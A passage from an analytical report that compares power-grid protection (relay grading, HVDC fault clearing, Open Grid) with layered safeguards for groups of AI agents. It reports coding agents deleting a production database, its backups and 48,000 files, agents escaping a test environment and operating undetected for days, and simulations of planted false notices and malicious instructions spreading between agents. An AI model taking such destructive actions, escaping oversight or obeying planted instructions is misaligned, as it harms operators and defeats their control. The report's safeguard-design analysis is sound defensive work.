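|---|---|---|
| Western grid, 2024 | 4.55% | Incorrect settings 41%, relay failures 14% |
| ReliabilityFirst, 2024 | 7.22% | Relay failures 22%, incorrect settings 17% |
| Texas, 2025 | 6.0% | Settings, logic and design errors 25%, faulty current or voltage inputs 18%, unknown 17% |

Incorrect settings were also the most common cause of misoperations in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, accounting for 17 of the 53 that WECC recorded. Such errors can affect either route. An engineer can choose too short a grading margin or enter the wrong transformer ratio in a differential relay.

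Only the western report breaks any of its cases down by type of protection. It does this for the 104 misoperations in 2024 that came from errors in settings, logic or design:

| Type of protection | Misoperations |
|---|---|
| Differential | 22 |
| Communication-assisted ("piloting elements") | 18 |
| Distance | 17 |
| Overcurrent | 14 |
| Coordination | 11 |
| Other or unspecified | 22 |

These figures can't be used to rank the two routes, because WECC does not say how many relays of each type were in service or how many events each type had to trip for or ignore. Twenty-two errors would be a good record for differential relays if they handled half of all faults, but a poor one if they handled a twentieth. The differential group also includes relays on transformers and busbars, where some of the errors have no equivalent on a line. For example, engineers had set some transformer relays so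 that they tripped on the inrush current, and had specified some current transformers with the wrong polarity.

Misoperation records also understate missed trips wherever utilities install two schemes, as they usually do on important lines, because the definition of a misoperation covers all the protection on a piece of equipment taken together. If a permissive scheme fails to trip but a differential scheme beside it clears the fault in time, no misoperation is recorded, although one is recorded if either scheme trips a healthy line.

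This may partly explain why all 16 misoperations that WECC attributes to communication failures were unnecessary trips, rather than failures to trip or slow trips. Twelve of them happened with no fault on the system. WECC suggests adding a small delay to ride through noise on a channel, if the network can tolerate the delay.

NERC may publish a more detailed analysis. Ndusorouwa (2026) said in July, in *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*, that a NERC working group planned to publish its first annual study of misoperations by the end of 2026. That study focuses on incorrect settings and relay failures, so it may not compare types of scheme either.

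### Why inverters favour differential protection

Solar plants, batteries and many wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that control their own output current. Such sources now make up a large share of some networks. Texas RE counts 88,887 of the 179,636 megawatts of capacity in Texas as inverter-based in 2025; inverter-based capacity was about half that in 2020.

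During a short circuit, a conventional generator supplies at least eight times its rated current, according to a 2024 comparison by Bruno and colleagues. An inverter supplies only 1.5 to 3 times, depending on its design. An inverter's current may lead or lag the voltage, whereas a conventional generator's lags by about 90 degrees. Inverters may also supply little or none of the unbalanced current that some relays use to find the direction of a fault.

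Overcurrent relays are affected most directly. Suppose a plant is rated at 400 amperes and the relay on its line is set to 500. A conventional generator would feed 3,200 amperes into a fault, and on a standard inverse curve with a time multiplier of 0.2, the relay would trip after 0.74 seconds. An inverter at the bottom of its range would feed 600 amperes, and the relay would take 7.7 seconds. The engineer cannot lower the setting much, because it has to stay above the normal load of 400 amperes.

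The effect on distance relays is less obvious, since the strength of the source does not change the impedance they measure during a solid short circuit. But if the fault has a resistance R, such as an arc, and current also arrives from the other end, the relay measures

Z = Z_F + R × (1 + I_other / I_own)

where Z_F is the line impedance as far as the fault, I_own is the current from the relay's end and I_other is the current from the other end. With equal currents, a 2-ohm arc adds 4 ohms to the reading. If the inverter end supplies 600 amperes and the other end 6,000, the same arc adds 2 × (1 + 10) = 22 ohms at the inverter end. If the two currents are also out of phase, part of the addition looks like reactance, and the relay misjudges the distance. The unusual angle of the inverter's current can confuse its sense of direction as well.

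A differential relay adds the two currents, so it measures up to 6,600 amperes for this fault and can trip both ends. In a 2021 sequel to their earlier paper, Thompson and Heidfeld list weak terminals and unconventional sources among the reasons line differential schemes are becoming more common. Directional comparison works less well because the relay at the inverter end may not detect the fault. In the permissive form, that end then sends no permission signal unless the engineer adds an echo. In the blocking form, the strong end can still trip, but the inverter end needs another signal to open its breaker.

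The differential relay's advantage depends on a strong source at one end of the line or the other. If the strong end of this line is open, the relay can measure only the inverter's 600 amperes. Thompson and Heidfeld want the smallest internal fault current to be two to three times the pickup, which would limit the pickup to between 200 and 300 amperes. They would also like the pickup to be 10% to 20% above the load, or at least 440 amperes, so that the line does not trip if someone disconnects a current transformer by mistake during testing. No setting satisfies both conditions, so their rule is to use the lower value, which favours dependability.

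They also recommend the more sensitive comparisons of unbalanced current near inverters, but caution that many inverters suppress one component of that current, negative-sequence current. A comparison based on that component may therefore be less sensitive than expected. For faults to earth, the relay can instead use another component, zero-sequence current, because the transformer that connects the plant usually provides a path for it.

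## What do engineers do when they can neither wait nor locate the fault?

Engineers use non-selective tripping, which means they disconnect more than the faulty part, locate the fault once the current has stopped, and then restore the healthy parts. On alternating-current lines, they use a form of it mainly as a stopgap when a communication channel fails. On high-voltage direct-current grids, a fault current can within milliseconds exceed what the breakers can interrupt, and nearly every such system in service relies on non-selective tripping.

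### Trip, reclose, then grade

Zone 1 extension is one of the backups that Hodder and colleagues list for a failed differential channel. In the earlier example of two 40-ohm lines, it lengthens relay A's instant reach from 32 to 48 ohms, or 120% of the line. After a trip, an autorecloser closes the breaker again, and the relay returns to its normal reach and delays.

| Fault | First trip | If the fault has gone after reclosing | If the fault is still there |
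|---|---|---|---|
| On line 1, 38 ohms from relay A | Relay A trips at once, correctly | Line 1 is back in service | Relay A trips again after 0.33 s |
| On line 2, 42 ohms from relay A | Relays A and C both trip at once, and line 1 is lost needlessly | Both lines are back in service | Relay C trips at once, relay A resets, and line 1 stays in service |

The first trip does not distinguish between the two faults. Ordinary time grading does so on the second attempt, if a fault remains. On overhead lines, the fault has often gone by then, because many faults, such as lightning flashovers, disappear once the current stops. *P446SV*, a GE relay manual, adds that a temporary fault is less likely to become permanent if it is cleared instantly.

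According to the manual, the drawbacks are extra breaker operations and brief losses of supply to a substation. In the second row of the table, breakers A and C both open, so the substation between the two lines has no supply until breaker A recloses, unless other lines feed it.

The extension adds 16 ohms of instant reach, 8 on line 1 and 8 on line 2. If faults are equally likely everywhere, relay A trips line 1 needlessly as often as it clears a fault there sooner. If three lines like line 2 leave the middle substation, the needless trips triple. That may be acceptable for the few days a channel is out of service, but it is harder to justify all year. According to the manual, the engineer can leave the extension on permanently or activate it only when a channel fails.

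UCAIug's *Distance protection*, a request to add signals to a communication standard for substations, describes a similar rule. The relay extends its reach if signalling between the relays is out of service and the autorecloser is working. The autorecloser is needed to reconnect a line that trips needlessly. In this version the reach grows only to 100% of the line, so fewer healthy lines trip. However, because of measurement error, the relay still clears some faults near the far end only after the ordinary delay.

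### Why direct current leaves so little time

High-voltage direct current (HVDC) lines carry bulk power over long distances and under the sea. Converters at each end of a line connect it to the alternating-current (AC) network. Most HVDC systems are single links with two ends, but some newer ones join three or more converters in a grid.

Jovcic, Tang and Pang, in *Adopting Circuit Breakers for High Voltage DC networks*, explain why faults on DC grids are hard to clear. Alternating current falls to zero twice in every cycle, or every 10 milliseconds at 50 hertz. The arc between an ordinary breaker's contacts goes out at one of these zeros, so the breaker can interrupt very large currents within 20 to 60 milliseconds. Direct current has no zeros, so a DC breaker has to insert a voltage higher than the grid's to force the current down, and absorb the energy stored in the line.

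The current also rises quickly. Engineers put an inductor in series with each DC breaker to slow the rise. The voltage across an inductor equals its inductance times the rate at which the current changes, so with 400,000 volts across 0.1 henry, the current grows by

400,000 / 0.1 = 4,000,000 amperes per second

or 4,000 amperes every millisecond. A breaker that can interrupt 16,000 amperes therefore has about 4 milliseconds, including the time the relay takes to decide. Without interruption, the current could reach 20,000 to 60,000 amperes in the example grid that Jovcic and colleagues describe, or 10 to 30 times the rated current.

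The converters allow little time either. They typically block (switch off their own semiconductors) when the current reaches about twice its rated value or the voltage falls to 80%. Jovcic and colleagues report that the converters nearest a fault may block for 10 to 30 milliseconds even with the fastest breakers. A grid can still recover from any line fault if detecting the fault and opening the breaker together take no more than about 10 milliseconds.

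This rules out time grading, since even ABB's short margin of 150 milliseconds is 15 times too long. Differential protection is also too slow on long lines. Light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel through 500 kilometres of optical fibre, and in that time the current in the example grows by 10,000 amperes. According to GE Vernova's *Implementing the Protection and Control of Future HVDC Grids*, real channels can add up to 100 milliseconds of delay on lines over 500 kilometres, where intermediate stations may have to forward the message.

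### How much of the grid to stop

*Topology Optimization for DC Circuit Breaker Placement in HVDC Switching Stations* (Van Deyck, Van Acker and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all HVDC systems in service, perhaps all but one, clear faults non-selectively. The converters block, but their diodes still pass current into the fault, so breakers on the AC side must open. Once the current has died away, a simple switch isolates the faulty cable and the converters restart the rest of the system.

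Stopping every converter does almost no extra harm on a link with two ends, because a cable fault already puts the link, or the affected half of it, out of service until somebody repairs it. On a grid with many ends, a fault on any one cable stops every converter, even though the other cables are healthy.

The opposite choice is fully selective clearing, in which every line has DC breakers and only the faulty line stops. DC breakers are expensive, so engineers have come up with a compromise. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) describes partially selective clearing, in which DC breakers divide the grid into a few zones. A fault stops its whole zone, and cheaper switches inside the zone isolate the faulty element once the current has stopped.

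European engineers classify what happens to each part of the grid as continuous operation, temporary stop or permanent stop:

| Class | What happens | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation | The part stays connected, though its power may dip | Recovery within roughly 100 milliseconds |
| Temporary stop | The part is healthy but loses power along with the faulty element, then restarts | From tenths of a second to several seconds |
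| Permanent stop | The part is faulty, or has lost its only connection | Until repair |

In laboratory tests by Chaffey, Rahman and colleagues, reported in *Demonstration of Multi-vendor Protection Systems for Multiterminal VSC-HVDC Networks*, power on the healthy lines recovered in less than 71 milliseconds on average with fully selective protection. Van Deyck, Chaffey and Van Hertem (2025), in *Shortlisting Protection Configurations for HVDC Grids and Electrical Energy Hubs*, estimate that a temporary stop lasts up to several seconds. The choice of strategy mainly determines how much healthy equipment stops temporarily and hardly changes what stops permanently.

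How much that matters depends on the AC networks around the grid. Continental Europe plans for the sudden loss of up to 3 gigawatts. According to Jovcic and colleagues, the converters under consideration for a North Sea grid are rated at 1.5 to 2 gigawatts each. A non-selective stop could therefore exceed the limit if two of the larger converters were delivering full power to the same network.

Van Deyck and colleagues calculate how many DC breakers are worth buying for a hub that connects two offshore wind farms to Belgium, Great Britain and Denmark. They assume one fault every 15 years per 100 kilometres of cable. The hub has 1,020 kilometres, so it can expect about two faults every three years. Multiplying the chance of each fault by the cost of the power imbalance it causes gives the total risk, in arbitrary units of cost:

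| DC breakers, each in its best position | Risk | Reduction from the last breaker added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,752 | – |
| 1 | 886 | 866 |
| 2 | 800 | 86 |
| 3 | 723 | 77 |
| 4 | 697 | 26 |

One breaker halves the risk, and each further breaker removes 5% or less of the original total, so at a price of 500 units per breaker, the best number is one. The paper lists the first reduction as 886, but the difference between the first two rows is 866.

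The best position for that breaker puts the 700-kilometre cable to Denmark in the same zone as a Belgian connection, even though the Danish cable is the most likely to fail. Denmark and Belgium can then go on exchanging power when a cable in the other zone fails. The costs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If cables fail only once in 50 years per 100 kilometres, no breaker is worth 500 units.

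### Open Grid: open first, sort afterwards

A grid with DC breakers on every line can also stop too much on purpose, but for a much shorter time. Barker and Whitehouse proposed this in 2012 under the name Open Grid. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Evaluation of “Open Grid” protection strategy for a DC Network*, a study from Cardiff University and GE, worked out the rules and simulated them:

1. Each relay samples the voltage and current at its own breaker every 20 microseconds. It orders a trip if, for ten samples in a row, the voltage is below a threshold and the current is changing faster than a set rate.
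2. Every breaker that meets this test opens, whether its line is faulty or not.
3. Once the current has stopped, each relay measures the voltage left on its line.
4. If the steady part of that voltage is high, the relay recloses its breaker. If it is close to zero, the breaker stays open.

The first step uses both voltage and current because either alone could give a wrong result. A disturbance on the AC side can lower the voltage without any fault on the DC grid, and normal current varies too much from line to line to set a good threshold on current alone.

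The third step works because a line behaves like a long capacitor. When the breakers at both ends open, a healthy line keeps its charge, while a faulty line discharges through the fault.

In the first simulation, two parallel overhead lines, each 200 kilometres long, join two converters at plus and minus 200,000 volts. At 10 milliseconds, a solid short circuit occurs between the poles halfway along one line. The voltage drop takes half a millisecond to reach the end of the line. The faulty line's breakers open at 11 milliseconds and the healthy line's at 11.4, before any relay has located the fault.

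The voltage on both lines swings widely at first, with amplitudes of 256 kilovolts on the faulty line and 286 on the healthy one, so the relays could not tell them apart from a single reading. They therefore filter out the oscillation over a moving window, which leaves a steady voltage of 131.6 kilovolts on the healthy line and less than 0.1 on the faulty one. With a threshold of 50 kilovolts, the relays reclose the healthy line. They can take several milliseconds to do this because no fault current is flowing.

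A fault with a resistance of 400 ohms is harder to handle. The breakers open almost as quickly, at 11.2 and 11.7 milliseconds, but the healthy line keeps only about 31 kilovolts, so a 50-kilovolt threshold would leave it disconnected. Wang and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to 20 kilovolts and waiting longer for a stable reading. With the lower threshold, however, a relay could treat a faulty line as healthy and reclose onto the short circuit.

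They add a second test that uses what happened before the breakers opened. Each relay adds up the change in current at its own end to find whether extra charge flowed into or out of the line. Extra charge flows into a faulty line from both ends, but it flows out of at least one end of a healthy line, towards the fault elsewhere.

A relay that measures an outward flow can cancel its trip, because a hybrid DC breaker diverts the current into semiconductor switches before interrupting it. If it does, the line stays charged from that end, and the breaker at the other end recloses when it measures the voltage. The test resembles directional comparison, except that neither relay has to wait for a message.

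In a larger simulation with four converters and four lines, the breakers isolated the faulty line in 0.85 milliseconds and limited the current to 1.5 times its rated value. On the healthy lines, two breakers cancelled their trips and others opened and reclosed. All the healthy lines were back in service within 7 milliseconds.

These results show that the method can work, but not how reliable it would be. All three faults were at the midpoint of an overhead line. Wang and colleagues proposed the 20-kilovolt threshold for a fault whose residual voltage they already knew, whereas an engineer would have to choose a single setting that works for every fault the line might have. The simulations also don't show what happens when a breaker jams or a voltage sensor gives a wrong reading.

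### Does it help to skip the location step?

GE Vernova reports that, in initial results, Open Grid cut the energy each breaker must absorb by about 95% compared with a scheme that spends 20 milliseconds locating the fault before a 5-millisecond breaker opens. The energy stored in an inductor is proportional to the square of the current. If the current rises steadily from zero, opening after 5 milliseconds instead of 25 cuts the current to a fifth and the energy to a twenty-fifth, a reduction of 96%. Acting sooner could therefore account for the whole benefit, and a selective scheme would gain nearly as much if it could locate the fault quickly enough.

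Prototype relays can now do that. Chaffey and colleagues connected two of them to a real-time simulation of a Scottish HVDC link and applied faults at 53 places along a cable, three times each. Neither relay missed a fault. One responded 0.11 to 0.17 milliseconds after the disturbance reached it, and the other took 0.45 to 0.57 milliseconds.

The relays use only local measurements. The series inductors help by smoothing out the sudden change that a fault beyond them causes, much as a transformer creates a step in fault current that lets an overcurrent relay trip at once. Wang and colleagues object that fast local methods may miss high-resistance faults. This is a weakness, but such faults also make Open Grid's sorting step less certain.

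Open Grid's other advantage is that several breakers share the work of interrupting the current. Geebelen, Leterme and Van Hertem tested this in a simulated four-terminal grid in *Analysis of DC breaker requirements for different HVDC grid protection schemes*. Neighbouring breakers reduced the energy in the faulty line's breaker, provided they opened within the 2 milliseconds it needed to interrupt the current. Breakers further away opened too late to help but still disconnected healthy equipment, and one did not detect the fault at all. Geebelen and colleagues also criticise the unpredictable order of tripping and suggest that only the breakers next to the faulty line should open.

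Later work still shares the work among breakers but avoids most of the unnecessary disconnection. *Coordinated control of DC circuit breakers in multilink HVDC grid* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which neighbouring breakers limit the current in their lines without fully opening. This reduces the energy in the faulty line's breaker by 30% to 42% and shortens the recovery by 20 to 40 milliseconds.

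Converters can also help. *Non-Blocking Fault Current Limiting Control of Half-Bridge MMCs for MTDC Transmission* (2026) simulates converters that limit the current they feed into the fault until the line breakers open. In a four-terminal grid at ±525,000 volts, the current in all four converters stayed below the level at which they would have blocked. If this works in practice, it would give relays more time to locate the fault before any healthy part of the grid has to stop.

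### When stopping first works

Stopping more than the faulty part is useful only if the stop is brief and reversible. Open Grid needs breakers that can open and close again within milliseconds, and they can't keep repeating this indefinitely. A breaker at 400,000 volts may absorb 10 to 100 megajoules each time it interrupts a fault, which heats its absorbers. One mechanical design that Jovcic and colleagues describe also discharges a capacitor each time it opens, so it needs a second capacitor to open twice in quick succession.

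The fault must also leave a trace that can be measured after the stop. In Open Grid, that trace is the missing voltage on the faulty line. Zone 1 extension has no such measurement, so it restores the line and checks whether the fault current returns. This makes sense on overhead lines, but on underground or undersea cables, where almost all faults are permanent, restoring the line would usually repeat the short circuit.

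Finally, the wider system has to tolerate the interruption. Chaffey and colleagues tested a case in which a DC breaker fails to open. After 10 milliseconds the relay signals the neighbouring breakers to open, a fast switch isolates the faulty line while no current is flowing, and the neighbouring breakers reclose. Power recovered within 250 milliseconds in all 237 simulated faults, and they consider that delay possibly acceptable even for a weak AC network. A stop of several seconds across a multi-gigawatt grid might not be acceptable. The same three conditions would apply to a safeguard that halts a whole group of AI agents.

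### What grids use in 2025 and 2026

Non-selective clearing is still normal, even on some links with more than two ends. Chaffey and colleagues report that the three-ended Caithness-Moray-Shetland link in Scotland was designed to rely on AC breakers, with no plans to add DC breakers.

The exception Van Deyck and colleagues mention is in China, and their references suggest it is the Zhangbei grid near Beijing. Hitachi Energy's *Zhangbei* describes it as the first meshed grid of its type with four stations, carrying up to 4,500 megawatts at 500,000 volts. On 9 June 2020, engineers deliberately short-circuited the grid. According to Tsinghua University, which helped develop the breakers, two of them interrupted the current in 3 milliseconds and then reclosed. China's earlier five-terminal Zhoushan project also has a DC breaker, but that alone does not make the whole grid selective.

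New projects in Europe are moving towards selective or partially selective clearing. Enlit, a trade publication, reports that Germany's four transmission operators are working with Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy to develop hubs with DC breakers. Windtech International's *GE Vernova enters into innovation agreement with German grid transmission operators* gives a schedule for GE Vernova's 525,000-volt breaker, with design until December 2025, implementation from 2026 and commercial deployment by 2029. Hitachi Energy (2026) launched a product in June that it says interrupts a DC fault in less than 3 milliseconds at up to 525,000 volts.

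Even when these hubs have breakers, clearing a fault may mean disconnecting healthy lines if the breakers are not properly coordinated, according to *Travelling-Wave-Based Protection of DC Hubs in Bipolar HVDC Grids* (2026). Open Grid would deliberately disconnect healthy lines for a few milliseconds, but it appears not to have progressed beyond simulation.

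## How long can a safeguard for AI agents afford to wait?

Engineers can grade delays in a power network because they know roughly how long the equipment withstands a fault and how long a breaker takes to open. With AI agents, the corresponding times vary much more. An outer safeguard can afford to wait for an inner one only if

D + I + F + S < H

where H is the time from the first faulty action until the harm becomes serious or irreversible.

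- D is the time it takes to detect that something is wrong.
- I is the longest time the inner safeguard needs to deal with it.
- F is a safety allowance.
- S is the time the outer safeguard needs to stop the agents.

Each further layer adds another I and F. A safeguard "cannot wait" when the sum exceeds H.

### When harm grows during the wait

Some harms grow while the safeguards wait, rather than striking at a single deadline. Suppose an error starts in one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every 10 seconds. Three layers of safeguards, with a grading margin of 30 seconds, act after 30, 60 and 90 seconds, from the innermost outwards. If the first two fail, the number doubles nine times before the outermost layer acts, so the error reaches 2⁹ = 512 agents.

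With n layers, a margin of m seconds and a doubling time of T seconds, the number grows by a factor of 2^(n × m / T). For three layers and a doubling time of 10 seconds:

| Margin (s) | Outermost layer acts after (s) | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 512-fold |
| 10 | 30 | 8-fold |
| 5 | 15 | 2.8-fold |

An operator who accepts tenfold growth could set a margin of about 11 seconds.

In a group of just 30 agents, the error would reach everyone in about 49 seconds, so with 30-second margins only the innermost layer would act in time. If the error instead reached one new agent every 10 seconds, it would reach only nine more in 90 seconds. How long a safeguard can wait therefore depends on both how fast the spread starts and whether it accelerates.

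### How fast errors spread between agents

The measurements of spread come from simulations, which count rounds or steps instead of seconds. In a typical round, each agent reads what others have written and responds.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions, in each of six common frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice. This took at most three steps where all the agents read one another's messages. In a chain, the error moved one agent at a time. In one framework with a supervisor, the error reached the whole group when it started with the supervisor, but only 9.7% of the group when it started with a worker.

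They model the spread with an equation for s_i(t), the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j(t))]

β is the chance that an affected agent's message passes the error to a reader, and δ is the chance that an affected agent drops the error in a given round. The product Π runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one other agent.

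For groups in which every agent reads all the others, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The low δ means that such a group hardly corrects itself. If one of six agents is affected at the start, the equation gives an average of 2.8 affected agents after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three. An outer safeguard that waited two rounds would therefore act when most of the group was already affected.

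*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) also suggests that the first exchange is decisive. Groups of agents tried to establish a fact from partial observations. Without misinformation, 261 of 360 runs ended with a correct majority, but only 51 did when misinformation was present. About 85% of that gap already existed after the agents' first exchange of messages.

Spread was slower in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One agent promoted a false claim to five others for ten rounds, through messages and through articles on a simulated web. With Qwen models, the last agent to accept a claim did so after 3.7 to 5.1 rounds on average, excluding first-round acceptances. Spread was slowest when all the agents exchanged messages with one another, a layout that Xie and colleagues found to be among the fastest. Yu and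 colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance. By the end, 34% to 96% of agents had accepted the claims, depending mainly on the model.

Malicious instructions can spread among agents at a steady rate instead of accelerating. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 30 personal assistants that had no direct contact but read files their users shared. Malicious instructions in three files eventually reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, but at a roughly constant rate of one new assistant every two steps. Each assistant affected early on passed the instructions to 1.3 to 2.1 others. The rate was limited by how often an unaffected assistant happened to open an affected file. At that rate, waiting ten more steps would let the instructions reach about five more assistants.

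*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that if an affected agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its encounters, the spread tends to be exponential once each agent meets more than 1/p others. At p = 0.25, that is more than four. In the paper's tests, recent models from leading developers mostly resisted harmful ideas, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

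In most of these experiments, the researchers designed the false claim or instruction to spread, so ordinary mistakes may well spread more slowly. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined debates without an attacker. In one set of verified runs, agents adopted false information in 10% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the task. In another set, where one model received a plainly stated false fact, the rate was 60%.

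### Damage within seconds

An agent with access to files or accounts can do irreversible harm without affecting any other agent. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage that followed lasted 30 hours.

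TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relays the company's explanation that the hosting provider kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, and that its interface let a single call delete the volume without confirmation. A safeguard running alongside the agent would have had to detect the problem and revoke the agent's access within nine seconds. Even that might have been too slow, since the deletion may have been impossible to stop once the provider accepted the call. A check before the call could have taken as long as it needed.

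Backups on a separate system would also have helped, because the company could have restored most of its data from them. H therefore depends partly on what the operator can undo, and operators can lengthen H without making any safeguard faster.

A second incident, in September 2026, was slower. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Another TechRadar article, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, calls the deletion alleged. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a program that deletes the outer folder can also delete the contents of the linked one.

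The average rate was about 466 files per second. If it was steady, a safeguard that stopped the agent after 10 seconds would have saved 90% of the files, and one that took 30 seconds would have saved 71%. A late stop still prevents some of the damage from a stream of small actions like this, but none of the damage from a single large deletion or payment that has already happened, or from a message that has already gone to a client.

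Both incidents involved a single agent, so they show how quickly one agent can cause damage, but not how quickly a failure spreads through a group in real use.

### Harms that leave more time

False entries in shared records usually cause harm later, when someone relies on them. In one test, Yu and colleagues removed the agent promoting the false claim at round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. By round 10, average acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. Leaving the agent active raised acceptance by at most 2.6 points more.

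By round 5, stopping the source achieved little, so further delay made little difference. Corrections worked better. Articles refuting the claim reduced acceptance from 84% to 57%, and a correction sent to every agent reduced it to 28%. A safeguard that can only stop agents therefore has to act in the first few rounds. After that, the operator has more time but needs a way to correct what the agents have stored.

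Repair may get harder with time. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that several models turned short-term false memories into long-term ones. Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of erroneous material that had accumulated before they intervened. The average was 1.0 when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

The spread can also resume after a quiet period. In the simulation with shared files, one affected file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps, and some pauses lasted more than 20 steps. A time-graded relay can safely reset when the fault current stops, but a safeguard that reset whenever no new agents were affected would often do so too early.

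Limited evidence from simulations suggests that collusion leaves some time for review. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents that had adopted a harmful idea often discussed converting or isolating the others, but rarely took seriously harmful actions. The agents ran commands to contact other systems in only one of 20 trials. Less drastic steps, such as changing a start-up file so that the idea would persist, were much more common.

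Slow detection can use up even a long H. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and operated for days inside the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before anyone detected them. Grading margins of seconds or minutes would have made little difference there.

### How long the checks take

An automatic limit, such as a cap on deletions or spending, only has to compare two numbers, so its response time should be negligible compared with the seconds an agent may take to complete a single step.

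Checks that use a language model take longer. Xie and colleagues built one that intercepts every message between agents and splits it into separate claims. It compares each claim with those already confirmed, looks for evidence on uncertain ones, and returns a message for rewriting if it contradicts confirmed facts. They measured the time for a whole run of the group:

| Checking | Time per run (s, mean ± standard deviation) | Runs with an uninfected result |
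|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 ± 11.9 | 2% |
| Lightest | 149.7 ± 39.5 | 89% |
| Medium | 179.6 ± 44.3 | 93% |
| Strictest | 217.9 ± 53.7 | 94% |

Checking appears to have made a run about four to five times as long. The comparison is approximate because the first row comes from a separate test and the times in the other three cover only runs that ended with a usable, uninfected result. The table does not give the time for a single check, which depends on the message's length and the number of claims to verify.

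The error did not spread during the wait here, because the system held each message until its check was complete. Power engineers cannot do this, because a short circuit keeps burning until a relay acts. If a safeguard can hold an action before it takes effect, a slow check delays the work but does not increase the harm. But the safeguard must also be able to block the action. A version that checked messages without blocking any took 86 seconds per run and kept only 3% of the results uninfected.

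Published response times for people who review AI agents are scarce. As a rough comparison, the grid standard on relays and load allows operators 15 minutes. Both deletions described above took less than two minutes, and in the doubling example, 15 minutes is enough time for 90 doublings. Human review therefore suits slow harms and decisions about actions the system has already put on hold.

### Setting a margin when the check's duration varies

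Model-based checks vary far more in duration than the relay in ABB's example, which could be 8% late. In the table above, the standard deviation alone is about a quarter of the mean, though part of that variation comes from the agents' own work.

Suppose an outer safeguard waits for an inner check with a mean duration of 149.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 39.5. If the durations follow a normal distribution, 1% of checks take longer than about 242 seconds. If the operator knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the wait that guarantees no more than 1% is

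149.7 + √99 × 39.5 ≈ 543 seconds

So not knowing the distribution more than doubles the wait.

The slowest checks may also be the most important. In the design by Xie and colleagues, uncertain claims can require further verification and rejected messages go back for rewriting. A check therefore tends to take longer when something is wrong, which is the opposite of how an inverse-time relay behaves.

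One remedy is to give the inner check a deadline and treat any check that misses it as failed. The outer safeguard can then wait a fixed time, but the deadline also stops some agents that have done nothing wrong. With the normal distribution above, a deadline of 200 seconds would cut off about one check in ten.

### Counting actions or money instead of seconds

Agents work at very different speeds, so a delay set in seconds can allow anything from one action to thousands. An operator can instead grade safeguards by the number of actions or the amount of money at stake.

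Suppose ten agents share a group spending limit of $2,500 a day. Each also has its own daily limit of $1,000 but normally spends no more than $150. If one agent starts making wrong payments, its own limit stops it at $1,000. The group has then spent at most 1,000 + 9 × 150 = $2,350, so the other nine can continue. If the agent's own limit fails, the group limit halts all ten at $2,500, whether the spending took a second or a whole day. The grading margin is the $150 between $2,350 and $2,500, which is enough for one faulty agent but not for two. With two, the total could otherwise reach $3,200, so the group limit could halt all ten agents even though both individual limits had worked.

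A limit on the number of actions would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent deleted everything with one call. The limit would have to reflect what each action puts at risk, for example by counting the deletion of a storage volume as the deletion of every file on it. The safeguard would then have to estimate how much is at risk before the action takes place.

For errors that spread, the operator could limit how many new agents may read a message before it has been checked. By the rule of thumb in *Mind Viruses*, a limit below 1/p should prevent exponential growth, where p is the probability that an agent that reads the message adopts its goal. In the simulation with shared files, however, assistants that opened an affected file adopted its goal in 69% to 100% of cases. At those rates, even two readers per file would produce more than one new case on average.

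Delays can also shorten as the anomaly grows. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, propose checking more often as the risk rises in real time, though they offer no measurements. The very inverse curve that engineers use for relays shows how such a rule could work. Suppose an agent may delete five files per second, r is its actual rate divided by five, and the safeguard stops it after

t = 60 / (r − 1) seconds

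The safeguard would stop the agent after 60 seconds at twice the allowed rate, and after 10 seconds at seven times the allowed rate. At 466 files per second, it would stop the agent after 0.65 seconds, when about 300 files had been deleted instead of 48,000. In all three cases, the agent deletes 300 files more than the allowed rate permits, because the excess rate, 5 × (r − 1), multiplied by t is always 300. A delay that shortens with the rate in this way is therefore equivalent to a fixed limit on excess actions.

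This works for deletions and payments because the measured rate rises with the damage. False statements offer no comparable quantity to measure, and the most harmful ones may look the most ordinary. In tests with four Qwen models, Yu and colleagues found average acceptance of 98% for highly plausible false claims and 82% for impossible ones. A delay that was shorter for more unusual-looking claims would therefore be longest for the claims that spread best.

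## Can measurement locate a failing AI agent in time?

When one operator runs all the agents, it can get most of what unit protection needs, because messages and tool calls already pass through software that can record, timestamp and block them. The obstacle is finding a quantity that should balance between what enters an agent and what leaves it. An operator can check money this way but not truth, so most attempts to locate a failing agent rely on a language model's judgement.

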